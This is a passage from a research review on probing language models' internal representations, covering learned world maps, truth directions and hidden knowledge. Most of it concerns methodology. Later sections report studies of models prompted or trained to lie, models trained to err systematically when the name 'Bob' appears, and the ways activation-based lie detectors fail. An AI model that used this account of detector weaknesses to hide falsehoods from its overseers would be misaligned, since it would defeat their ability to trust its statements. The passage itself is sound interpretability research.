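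Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, calculated how well a probe could predict a place's coordinates from its country alone. Giving every place the average coordinates of its true country yields an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the language models.

Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. For each place in the missing country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. An error of 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving out the country raised the error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119). Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak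 evidence for a real map, because the model could also have directions for larger regions that cross national borders.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. One unit in the smallest model had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they held it at different values while the model completed sentences of the form "… was written in 19", the predicted decade changed for all three works they tried. The unit can therefore influence a date, but its usual role is less clear. Of the ten passages where switching it off hurt the model's predictions most, only two required the model to predict a digit of a year, and most required it to predict the next word of a title. They did not try moving a place's representation along the probe's latitude or longitude direction to see whether the model's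 answers about the place changed.

### How word counts can contain a map

The main objection to the map is that places near each other are often mentioned together. Liétard and colleagues give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but appear together in phrases such as "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö". Suppose four towns lie 10, 20, 30 and 40 kilometres from a port, and in every thousand mentions they appear with the port 40, 30, 20 and 10 times. The distance is then 50 minus the count. A linear probe trained on the counts for three of the towns would predict the fourth town's distance exactly, even though no text states a distance and no neural network is involved.

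Real counts do not fall in a straight line, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, prove that the argument still works. Methods such as Word2Vec in effect compress a table whose entries are approximately

log(Pᵢⱼ / (PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the chance of finding words i and j near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate frequencies. If the entry depends only on how far apart two places or dates are, the resulting vectors consist of waves, with slow waves the strongest. A linear probe can add waves together to recover the position x itself. On a scale from −1 to 1,

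x = (2/π)(sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …).

For x = 0.5, the first wave alone gives 0.64, the first three give 0.42 and the first five give 0.55. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their table, and the months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski", which are common at one time of year, supplied the missing information.

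The same objection applies to colour. According to Gurnee and Tegmark, Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained only on text represent colours in a way that reflects their perceptual structure. Later researchers found hues arranged in a circle, as on a colour wheel. This shows that text carries information about how colours look. But writers may well mention orange with red and yellow more often than with blue. If so, counts of which words appear together would already contain part of the arrangement. Karkada and colleagues suspect that they do, though their experiments cover only time and place.

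### The same probe on word vectors

Running the same probe on the same names, with word vectors in place of activations, shows how much of the map word statistics can supply. In 2025, Li and colleagues still thought that more work was needed before anyone could say the models had learned the geography that Gurnee and Tegmark found. Barenholtz has since made the comparison on two of Gurnee and Tegmark's data sets:

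| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia word vectors | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

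The word-vector rows average the vectors of the words in a name. The article vectors give each Wikipedia article its own vector, based on the words around links to it and the articles it is linked with, so two towns with the same name have different vectors. Article vectors close most of the gap between averaged word vectors and language models, which suggests that language models do better largely because they can identify which place or person a name refers to. Barenholtz adds that much of Llama-2's remaining lead comes from predicting the right country or century. Within countries, its predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.36, compared with 0.25 for the article vectors.

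The article vectors match Pythia's R² on coordinates, but their median error is twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama-2's. R² is based on squared errors, so the largest errors dominate it, and it is a poor measure of how precisely a probe locates a typical place. Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the article vectors because they come with the identity of each place and were trained on Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Llama-2 therefore represents location considerably better than these vectors do, but that could be because it learned richer word associations from far more text.

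Probes failed with every representation in a harder test that left whole continents out of their training data. When the probe was trained without any places in the Americas, its median error in longitude there was 142 degrees with GloVe and 153 degrees with Llama-2. If the activations held a single worldwide scale of longitude, the probe should have extended it to the Americas much more accurately.

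Whether the map is learned in the sense defined earlier depends on what counts as the input. Llama-2 receives the tokens of a name, not a table of word counts. A probe for latitude had an R² of 0.53 on the average of those tokens' vectors before any processing, compared with 0.88 in a later layer. The network's layers therefore make location easier to decode. Barenholtz's results don't show whether they do this by placing cities on a map or by retrieving what texts associate with each city.

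### Stories and described scenes

Word associations are less useful when the facts exist only within the text. If a key in a story is in a box and someone carries the box to the kitchen, word counts from other texts can't show where the key is now.

Li and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas, who gave a tuned language model English descriptions of a series of actions in a restricted setting. They found evidence that the model's activations represented the resulting state. Their probes were significantly better than chance but far from perfect, so the model may have combined some tracking of the situation with rules of thumb. Li and colleagues call this a *local* world model because there is no evidence that the representation matters when the text is about something else.

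In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes on a small Llama-3.2 model identified the relation almost perfectly, but a program that searched each sentence for words such as "above" would do as well.

Tehenan and colleagues tested whether the model arranges spatial relations like directions in space, with opposites pointing in opposite directions. In a late layer, "left" and "right" came within 15 degrees of being exact opposites, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off, and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off, which makes them almost unrelated. When the researchers reduced the activations to the three dimensions along which the relations varied most, all three pairs came within about 12 degrees of being opposites.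 The sum of "above" and "right" was also closer to "above and right" in the reduced space, at 28 degrees away compared with 67 in the full space.

They then added one of these directions to the activations just before the model answered a question about where an object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 trials:

| Direction added | Matching answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
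| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

Steering worked far worse for "behind" than for "in front of". "Behind" is a single word, which counts against Tehenan and colleagues' suggestion that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens. "Behind" and "in front" were also almost exactly opposite in the reduced space, so the geometry there did not predict which edits would work.

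The successful edits show that the directions affect the answer, but not that an object has moved in an internal scene. Adding the "above" direction just before the model answers could simply make the word "above" more likely. A better test would check a consequence of the new position, such as which of two other objects is now closer to the moved one.

### Real coordinates and invented cities

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small six-layer transformers on data that contained no ordinary language. The data covered 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number so that the names carried no associations. Without ever receiving a city's coordinates, the models learned to complete lines such as "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769", which gives the distance between two cities in tenths of a degree. The other six tasks were to find angles, compass directions,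 the area of a triangle and the perimeter of a shape, and to determine whether a city lies inside a shape and whether two lines cross.

A linear probe could recover the coordinates almost perfectly from the activations of models trained on any single task except line crossing. Training on line crossing failed on its own but succeeded alongside any other task. Park considers it unsurprising that the coordinates can be decoded, since the answers depend on them. The rest of the representation varied a good deal. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, while training on compass directions produced separate clusters. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, pairs of models trained on different single tasks scored as low as 0.48, but all pairs of models trained on two tasks each scored above 0.84. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the world map was visible in the main directions of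 variation without any probe.

Park tested whether this model could extend its map by inventing 100 cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, and training the model further on 100,000 questions involving them. In each run, all the questions came from one task, and Park mixed in some of the original data so that the model would not forget the other cities. After training on angles, the model became much better at using Atlantis in every other task. It must therefore have learned something about where the new cities are that it could use across tasks, which is good evidence that the tasks share a map. After training on distances, it could use Atlantis only for distances.

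Adding a second task did not solve the problem. Park expected a model trained on two tasks to do at least as well as one trained on the better of the two alone, but models trained on pairs that included distance consistently did worse than that. Park also trained a linear probe on 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to Atlantis. Its errors were nearly ten times larger when the further training had included distances than when it had not. When a model's training had included Atlantis from the start, a probe located Atlantis as accurately as any other city, so the mid-ocean position did not cause the errors.

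Park's explanation is that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the activation space that the other tasks don't use, though the experiments don't test this directly. If that is right, a coordinate probe could fail on Atlantis even though the model answers distance questions about it correctly.

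## Truth directions in language models

If a language model's activations for "Malmö" show roughly where the city is, its activations for "Malmö is in Denmark" might show that the statement is false. A truth direction is a single direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones.

### Why predicting text might involve truth

Next-token prediction trains a model without labeling any statement true or false. If a document continues "the Earth is" with "flat", the model scores better by predicting "flat". In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate people can learn their misconceptions, and that a model trained to earn high ratings can learn to make errors that raters miss.

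Still, whether a sentence is true can help predict the next one. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives the example of "The sun orbits the Earth", which is likely to be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception. "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by a sentence about the other planets.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest a more general reason. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. To test whether this could produce a truth direction, they generated artificial data in which each example names two subjects and gives an attribute for each, like two cities and their countries. With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model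 that has memorised the correct attributes can check the first one before deciding how far to rely on its memory for the second. When there are many possible attributes, this saves

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on each second attribute. The saving is one bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

Training on 99% true examples gave a one-layer transformer a smaller incentive to distinguish true from false examples, but it still learned to do so. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 training batches, but at that stage it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was wrong. A linear probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the model began to assign a lower probability to the memorised second attribute when the first was false.

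Ravfogel and colleagues explain the mechanism with a simplified version of the network. This network retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and subtracts the attribute given in the text. The resulting vector is shorter when the two match, because they partly cancel. A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length directly, but transformers also rescale their activations to a standard length, which converts it into a difference that the probe can detect.

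The evidence that real text behaves like the artificial data is weaker. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, 2.09% of events were labelled false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report of two cancelled meetings would count as two false events. The behaviour of Llama-3-8B is better evidence. The model was 4.55 times less likely to complete a sentence correctly after two false statements than after two true ones.

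### Classifiers trained on labelled statements

Azaria and Mitchell compiled 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a detail from another entry, such as giving hydrogen another element's atomic number. Their probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, and they always tested it on a topic missing from its training data.

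Probes at the best layers averaged 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. The same type of probe reached only 54% on activations from BERT, so the wording alone probably gave few clues to whether a statement was true. OPT's accuracy was also about 54% when it was shown a few labelled examples and asked directly whether a statement was true.

When Azaria and Mitchell trained their probe on shuffled labels, it got only 62.5% of its training examples right, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. They infer that it lacked the capacity to memorise arbitrary labels. That seems unlikely, because its first layer has over a million weights. A better explanation is that they trained it only briefly. The tests on new topics are much stronger evidence that the probe was not just memorising.

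Azaria and Mitchell also compared the probe with the probability that OPT gives to a whole sentence. "The Earth is flat" was thousands of times more probable than "The world is round and rotates", partly because it is shorter. But the probe gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second 62%. It did worse with rare words. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketeer" a 5% chance of being true, though Azaria and Mitchell count it as true because they use "basketeer" to mean a basketball player.

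### Searching for truth without labels

A probe would be most useful for statements that people can't check, but people can't label those statements. Burns and colleagues therefore developed *contrast-consistent search*, which uses no labels and relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). The researchers run both through the model and subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. They then train a linear probe p to minimise

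[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that avoids committing itself by answering 0.5 to everything. Here are the losses for four possible pairs of answers to the question about cats:

| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
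| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last row is wrong about cats but has the same loss as the first. The method can find a direction but not which end of it means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both possibilities on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy, so a score could never fall below 50%.

Averaged over five models and ten data sets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only one of the models that generates text the way today's chatbots do, the figures were 61.7%, 56.0% and 78.1%. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the real ones to mislead the models. Most models were not misled, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy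 on the same model did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after).

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that any yes-or-no feature of a question can satisfy Burns and colleagues' consistency conditions. Burns and colleagues had assumed that few features other than truth would. For example, let h(q) be 1 if the question q contains the letter "z" and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that outputs h(q) for the "Yes" text and 1 − h(q) for the "No" text has a loss of zero, although h(q) has nothing to do with the answer.

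The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, training often did find them. They gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of the unsupervised probes on the reviews fell to 50%, and many runs of contrast-consistent search separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. When they instead inserted a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes learned her opinion and not the sentiment of the review.

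In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice's general position without saying what she thought of each text. The runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights, and in nearly half of them the probe learned her opinion on the texts her position applied to. A simpler method, which takes the direction of greatest variation between the two texts in each pair, gave similar results throughout. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. Truth may often be that feature, but there is no way to tell from the loss.

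### The difference between two averages

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labels but used a simpler probe. They studied Llama-2 models with statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", which are easy to judge and follow a fixed pattern. Their truth direction is the average activation vector of the true statements minus that of the false ones:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

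An ordinary linear probe finds the direction that best separates the true training examples from the false ones. If another property, such as topic, lies along a direction that overlaps with the truth direction, the probe tilts away from the truth direction because this reduces interference from that property. The probe then classifies well, but its direction is a poor estimate of the truth direction. The difference of means doesn't tilt this way if the other property is equally common among true and false statements.

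To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, Marks and Tegmark showed the models two labelled examples followed by a new statement, such as a claim about the meaning of a Spanish word, and let them complete "This statement is:". They added θ to the activations at the end of false statements, and subtracted it for true ones. If D is the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", the effect on false statements is

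(D for edited false statements − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

A value of 0 means the edit did nothing, and 1 means it made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones. The effect on true statements was measured the same way.

| Probe's training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
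|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Ordinary linear probe | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Ordinary linear probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

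A direction learned from statements about cities changes whether the model labels statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. In the smaller model, the difference of means was much more effective at this than the ordinary probe, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

The last row makes these results harder to interpret, because its direction had up to 70% of the full effect even though it came from text that states no facts. Half of that text ends in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. In the vocabulary statements, truth and probability correlate at 0.95, so shifting the activations towards "likely" could have much the same effect as shifting them towards "true". Repeating the edits on negated vocabulary statements, where the correlation is −0.89, would separate the two explanations.

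### Why negation can reverse a probe

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probe for the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA and tested it on sentences containing "not". After training on the other topics, the probe classified 81% to 83% of ordinary scientific facts correctly, depending on the layer. It classified only 37% to 41% of negated facts correctly, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised its accuracy on negated facts to only 53% to 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probe had learned something that merely correlates with truth in its training data.

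Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, trace the failure to a second direction. Along the truth direction, all true statements lie on one side. Along the other, which we can call the polarity direction, affirmative statements separate in the same way but negated ones separate in reverse. Let g be the strength of the truth direction and k that of the polarity direction, and suppose the two are at right angles:

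| Statement | True? | Truth direction | Polarity direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | +g | +k |
| Paris is in Australia | no | −g | −k |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | +g | −k |
| Paris is not in France | no | −g | +k |

A difference-of-means probe trained only on the first two statements points along (g, k). It gives "Paris is in France" a score of g² + k², which is always positive, and "Paris is not in Australia" a score of g² − k². If g = 1 and k = 2, these scores are 5 and −3, so the probe wrongly labels the statement about Australia false. It also gives "Paris is not in France" a score of 3 and wrongly labels it true. With these values, the probe labels every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

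Training on all four statements solves the problem. The true ones then average (g, 0) and the false ones (−g, 0), so the difference between the two averages has no polarity component. This may be why adding negated statements helped Marks and Tegmark's probes.

In the last column of the table, the two statements that mention Paris and France have the same sign, even though only one contains "not". The polarity direction may therefore represent whether two things belong together, which Marks and Tegmark call "close association". Most of Azaria and Mitchell's false statements paired things that don't belong together, so their probe could have scored well by detecting association alone.

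*Truth is Universal* reports that using both directions distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. It also finds the same two-dimensional structure in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

### Nine tasks, layer by layer

Bürger and colleagues studied a single layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained linear probes at every layer of four models from the Llama and Gemma families, with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks require different amounts of work to check a statement:

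| Task | Example | Where truth becomes decodable |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France | Early to middle layers |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Count two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle layers |
| Count five cities | Exactly 2 of these five are in Germany | Late layers |
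| Count six cities | Exactly 2 of these six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late layers |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late layers |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Late layers |

The detailed results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. A probe trained on single facts was almost perfect on new facts from layer 4 onwards. But on negated facts, its AUROC was close to 0 at layers 4 to 10, so it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both kinds of fact well.

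Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations the polarity and truth directions each accounted for. At layer 7, the polarity direction accounted for about 0.38 and the truth direction for about 0.10. At layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had worked, each accounted for about 0.33. By layer 16, the truth direction accounted for more than the polarity direction, whose share was falling.

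These shares fit the Paris example, where each direction's share is proportional to the square of its strength. At layer 7, g² − k² is negative and the probe is backwards on negated statements. The difference is about zero at layer 12 and becomes positive in later layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction structure is a stage the model passes through rather than a universal property of truth representations. The structure is still a good account of why the earlier probes failed, but experimenters who can choose the layer can avoid much of the problem by using a later one.

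Truth directions transferred less well between tasks. At layer 25, the single-fact probe worked on negated facts, pairs of facts and counts of two cities, but did much worse on longer counts. A model can check a claim about two cities by comparing them, without counting. A probe trained on counts of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on counts of five, while a probe trained on counts of five reached 0.82. The drop began with lists of three cities.

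A probe trained on single arithmetic operations transferred well to the first three city tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.96. Associations between cities and countries cannot explain this, since the probe was trained only on arithmetic. But it did much worse on problems with more operations, and a probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on problems with three.

Those low scores may be partly due to the probes. Poulis and colleagues trained each arithmetic probe on 700 statements in 4,096 dimensions, so it could have fitted any labels. With more examples, the probes might have found a weak truth direction that they missed here. Harder statements were also longer, and the researchers did not measure whether the models could judge them correctly.

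They also tested the effect of an instruction by putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. With the instruction, the truth directions for the first three city tasks were almost perpendicular to those from bare statements. Probes trained on bare statements were less accurate on statements with the instruction, and at some layers their accuracy dropped sharply. But probes trained on one or two arithmetic operations with an instruction transferred better to the first three city tasks, with average AUROCs of 1.0 and 0.96. In the Gemma models, the improvement was clearest for transfer from counting.

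Two control experiments suggest that the word "Answer:" strongly affects the truth directions. The instruction changed them little when "Answer:" was left out. Even a meaningless opening sentence ("Green table running bright.") changed them when "Answer:" was included, though less than the instruction did with "Answer:", and without the same improvement in transfer. The model is about to output its verdict at "Answer:", so a probe there may be reading that verdict. A truth direction found in bare statements is therefore better evidence of emergent knowledge.

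### Do more capable models represent truth more consistently?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's view that the probing methods were at fault. They argue that the older models simply did not represent truth in a consistent way. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The table shows the number of topics on which the probes succeeded for each base model, which has only been through pretraining, and for the version with further training as an assistant:

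| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 | 6 |

Four kinds of probe gave similar results on all but the weakest models, which supports the view that differences in the results come from the models rather than the probes. On animal facts, the probes had an AUROC of 1.0 in the trained Llama-3.1-8B but 0.50 to 0.58 in a copy with random weights.

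However, Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, where Poulis and colleagues found the polarity and truth directions to be nearly balanced, so success on some topics and failure on others would be expected. The apparent improvement with capability could therefore partly reflect how far each model's chosen layer lies past the point where the two directions balance. Marks and Tegmark provide some independent support for a real improvement. In their 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction to true and false statements that one is smaller, but in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds separated in the same direction.

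Poulis and colleagues' four models had all received assistant training, which usually rewards correct answers, so that training might explain their results. But Bao and colleagues' base models did about as well as the assistants made from them, and Ravfogel and colleagues separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B. Truth directions therefore don't depend on assistant training, although pretraining text may also contain statements labelled true or false.

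A probe that handles negation can still fail on unusual wording. According to Poulis and colleagues, Haller and colleagues corrupted the statements they gave to a model in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (October 2025) and found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed. They concluded, in the words of their subtitle, that "truthfulness representations rely on superficial resemblance". This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' results, since their negated statements were as clean and conventional as the affirmative ones. Training on more varied statements may help. Poulis and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, in which probes trained on one task failed on others, but training on more than 40 data sets improved transfer.

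### Truth, familiarity, common belief and assertion

Among the statements that researchers usually label, the true ones are also more familiar, more widely believed and more likely to be said. A probe trained on these labels could be detecting any of those properties rather than truth.

There is fairly good evidence that truth probes detect more than how familiar a text is. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the statement false. A probe that measured only how probable a text is would get such statements wrong. Marks and Tegmark's probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on data of this kind, while their probes trained on factual statements generally did well in the larger models.

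A probe with two labels must classify a statement as true or false even if the model knows nothing about the subject, such as an obscure village. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with more than two classes.

None of these experiments separates truth from common belief. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limitation, which comes from their deliberate choice of uncontroversial statements. In Ravfogel and colleagues' artificial data, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject, so the mechanism they describe would mark a popular error as true. A direct test would use errors that people repeat more often than they correct, even though the training data contains good evidence against them. If the probe classified those errors as false, its output would reflect the evidence rather than the most common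 claim.

Several experiments separate truth from what a particular speaker would assert. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers usually still gave the right answer. The models therefore represented the truth without expressing it.

Probes seem to have more trouble detecting falsehoods when a model is playing a character. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight probes from earlier research on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, most often when the comparison was between correct and incorrect answers given under the same character prompt. If the correct answers come from ordinary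 prompts and the incorrect ones from character prompts, a probe can score well just by detecting that the model is playing a character.

Probes are also less reliable when the falsehood comes from training instead of a prompt. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) found that, across 31 models prompted to lie, lie detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors based on activations were much less accurate on models trained to state the opposite of what they believed.

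## Comparing what a probe reads with what the model says

Most of the truth probes in the last section classified statements that researchers had written. To find out whether a model has knowledge that its answers don't show, researchers score the possible answers to a question twice, once from the model's activations and once from its output probabilities, and compare how well each set of scores picks out the right answers.

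### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn this comparison into a definition of hidden knowledge. A single answer is a poor measure of what a model knows, because the model may answer differently next time, or may recognise "NYC" as correct but not "New York City". They therefore measure how well a scoring method S puts correct answers above plausible wrong ones. If A is the set of correct answers to a question and W the set of wrong ones,

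K = (number of pairs with S(correct) > S(wrong)) / (|A| × |W|).

This is the AUROC for the answers to one question, except that a tie counts as a failure. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

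Take an invented question, "Which company built the Halden 12 tractor?", with two correct answers and three wrong ones:

| Answer | Correct? | External score | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik | yes | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Norvik Motors | yes | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Brandt | no | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Halden | no | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ostra | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. By the external score, "Norvik" scores above "Halden" and "Ostra", and "Norvik Motors" scores above none of the wrong answers, so K = 2/6 = 0.33. By the probe score, "Norvik Motors" scores above all three wrong answers and "Norvik" above two, so K = 5/6 = 0.83. The relative gap is 5/2 − 1, or 150%. K* is 0 for both scores.

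A higher K doesn't always mean a better answer. Suppose one scorer ranks a correct answer first and the other correct answer last, which gives K = 3/6. Another ranks a wrong answer first and the two correct ones next, which gives K = 4/6. Only the first scorer would choose a correct answer. (Gekhman and colleagues make this point with the same arrangement but divide by 10, although their definition gives six pairs.)

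### Right answers that the model never produced

The study used about 1,700 questions per model, asking whom a person married, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which label represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had another language model grade them. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it.

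The three external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions. The probe had a higher K than the best external score for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. A smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B found a gap of 12.5%.

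For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. That fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck should explain few of these cases, because the probe had many candidates to rank. Questions about spouses, for example, averaged over 200 distinct candidate answers each.

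A probe can rank a correct answer first without classifying it as correct. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. For Gemma, the probe scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above all four wrong answers (K = 1), while the best external score ordered five of the eight correct-wrong pairs correctly. But the probe's highest score was 0.465, so someone using it to check answers one at a time, with a cut-off of 0.5, would have rejected all six.

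Gekhman and colleagues also tested how much the probe helps when it chooses the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, with the relative gap in K at the bottom:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's default answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| Most probable sampled answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Sampled answer with the highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
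| The same, with the right answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 |
| Relative gap in K | 14% | 48% | 57% |

The relative gap depends on how poor the external scores are as well as on how good the probe is. Gemma has the largest gap, 57%, even though it gains least from the probe. Llama reaches the highest accuracy but has the smallest gap, 14%, largely because asking it to check an answer works well. These percentages therefore don't measure how much knowledge the models fail to express.

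### A fairer competitor for the probe

The study trained the probe on 4,000 labelled answers but compared it with only three external scores, none of which were trained on labelled answers. The definition requires an internal score to beat every possible external score, including trained ones.

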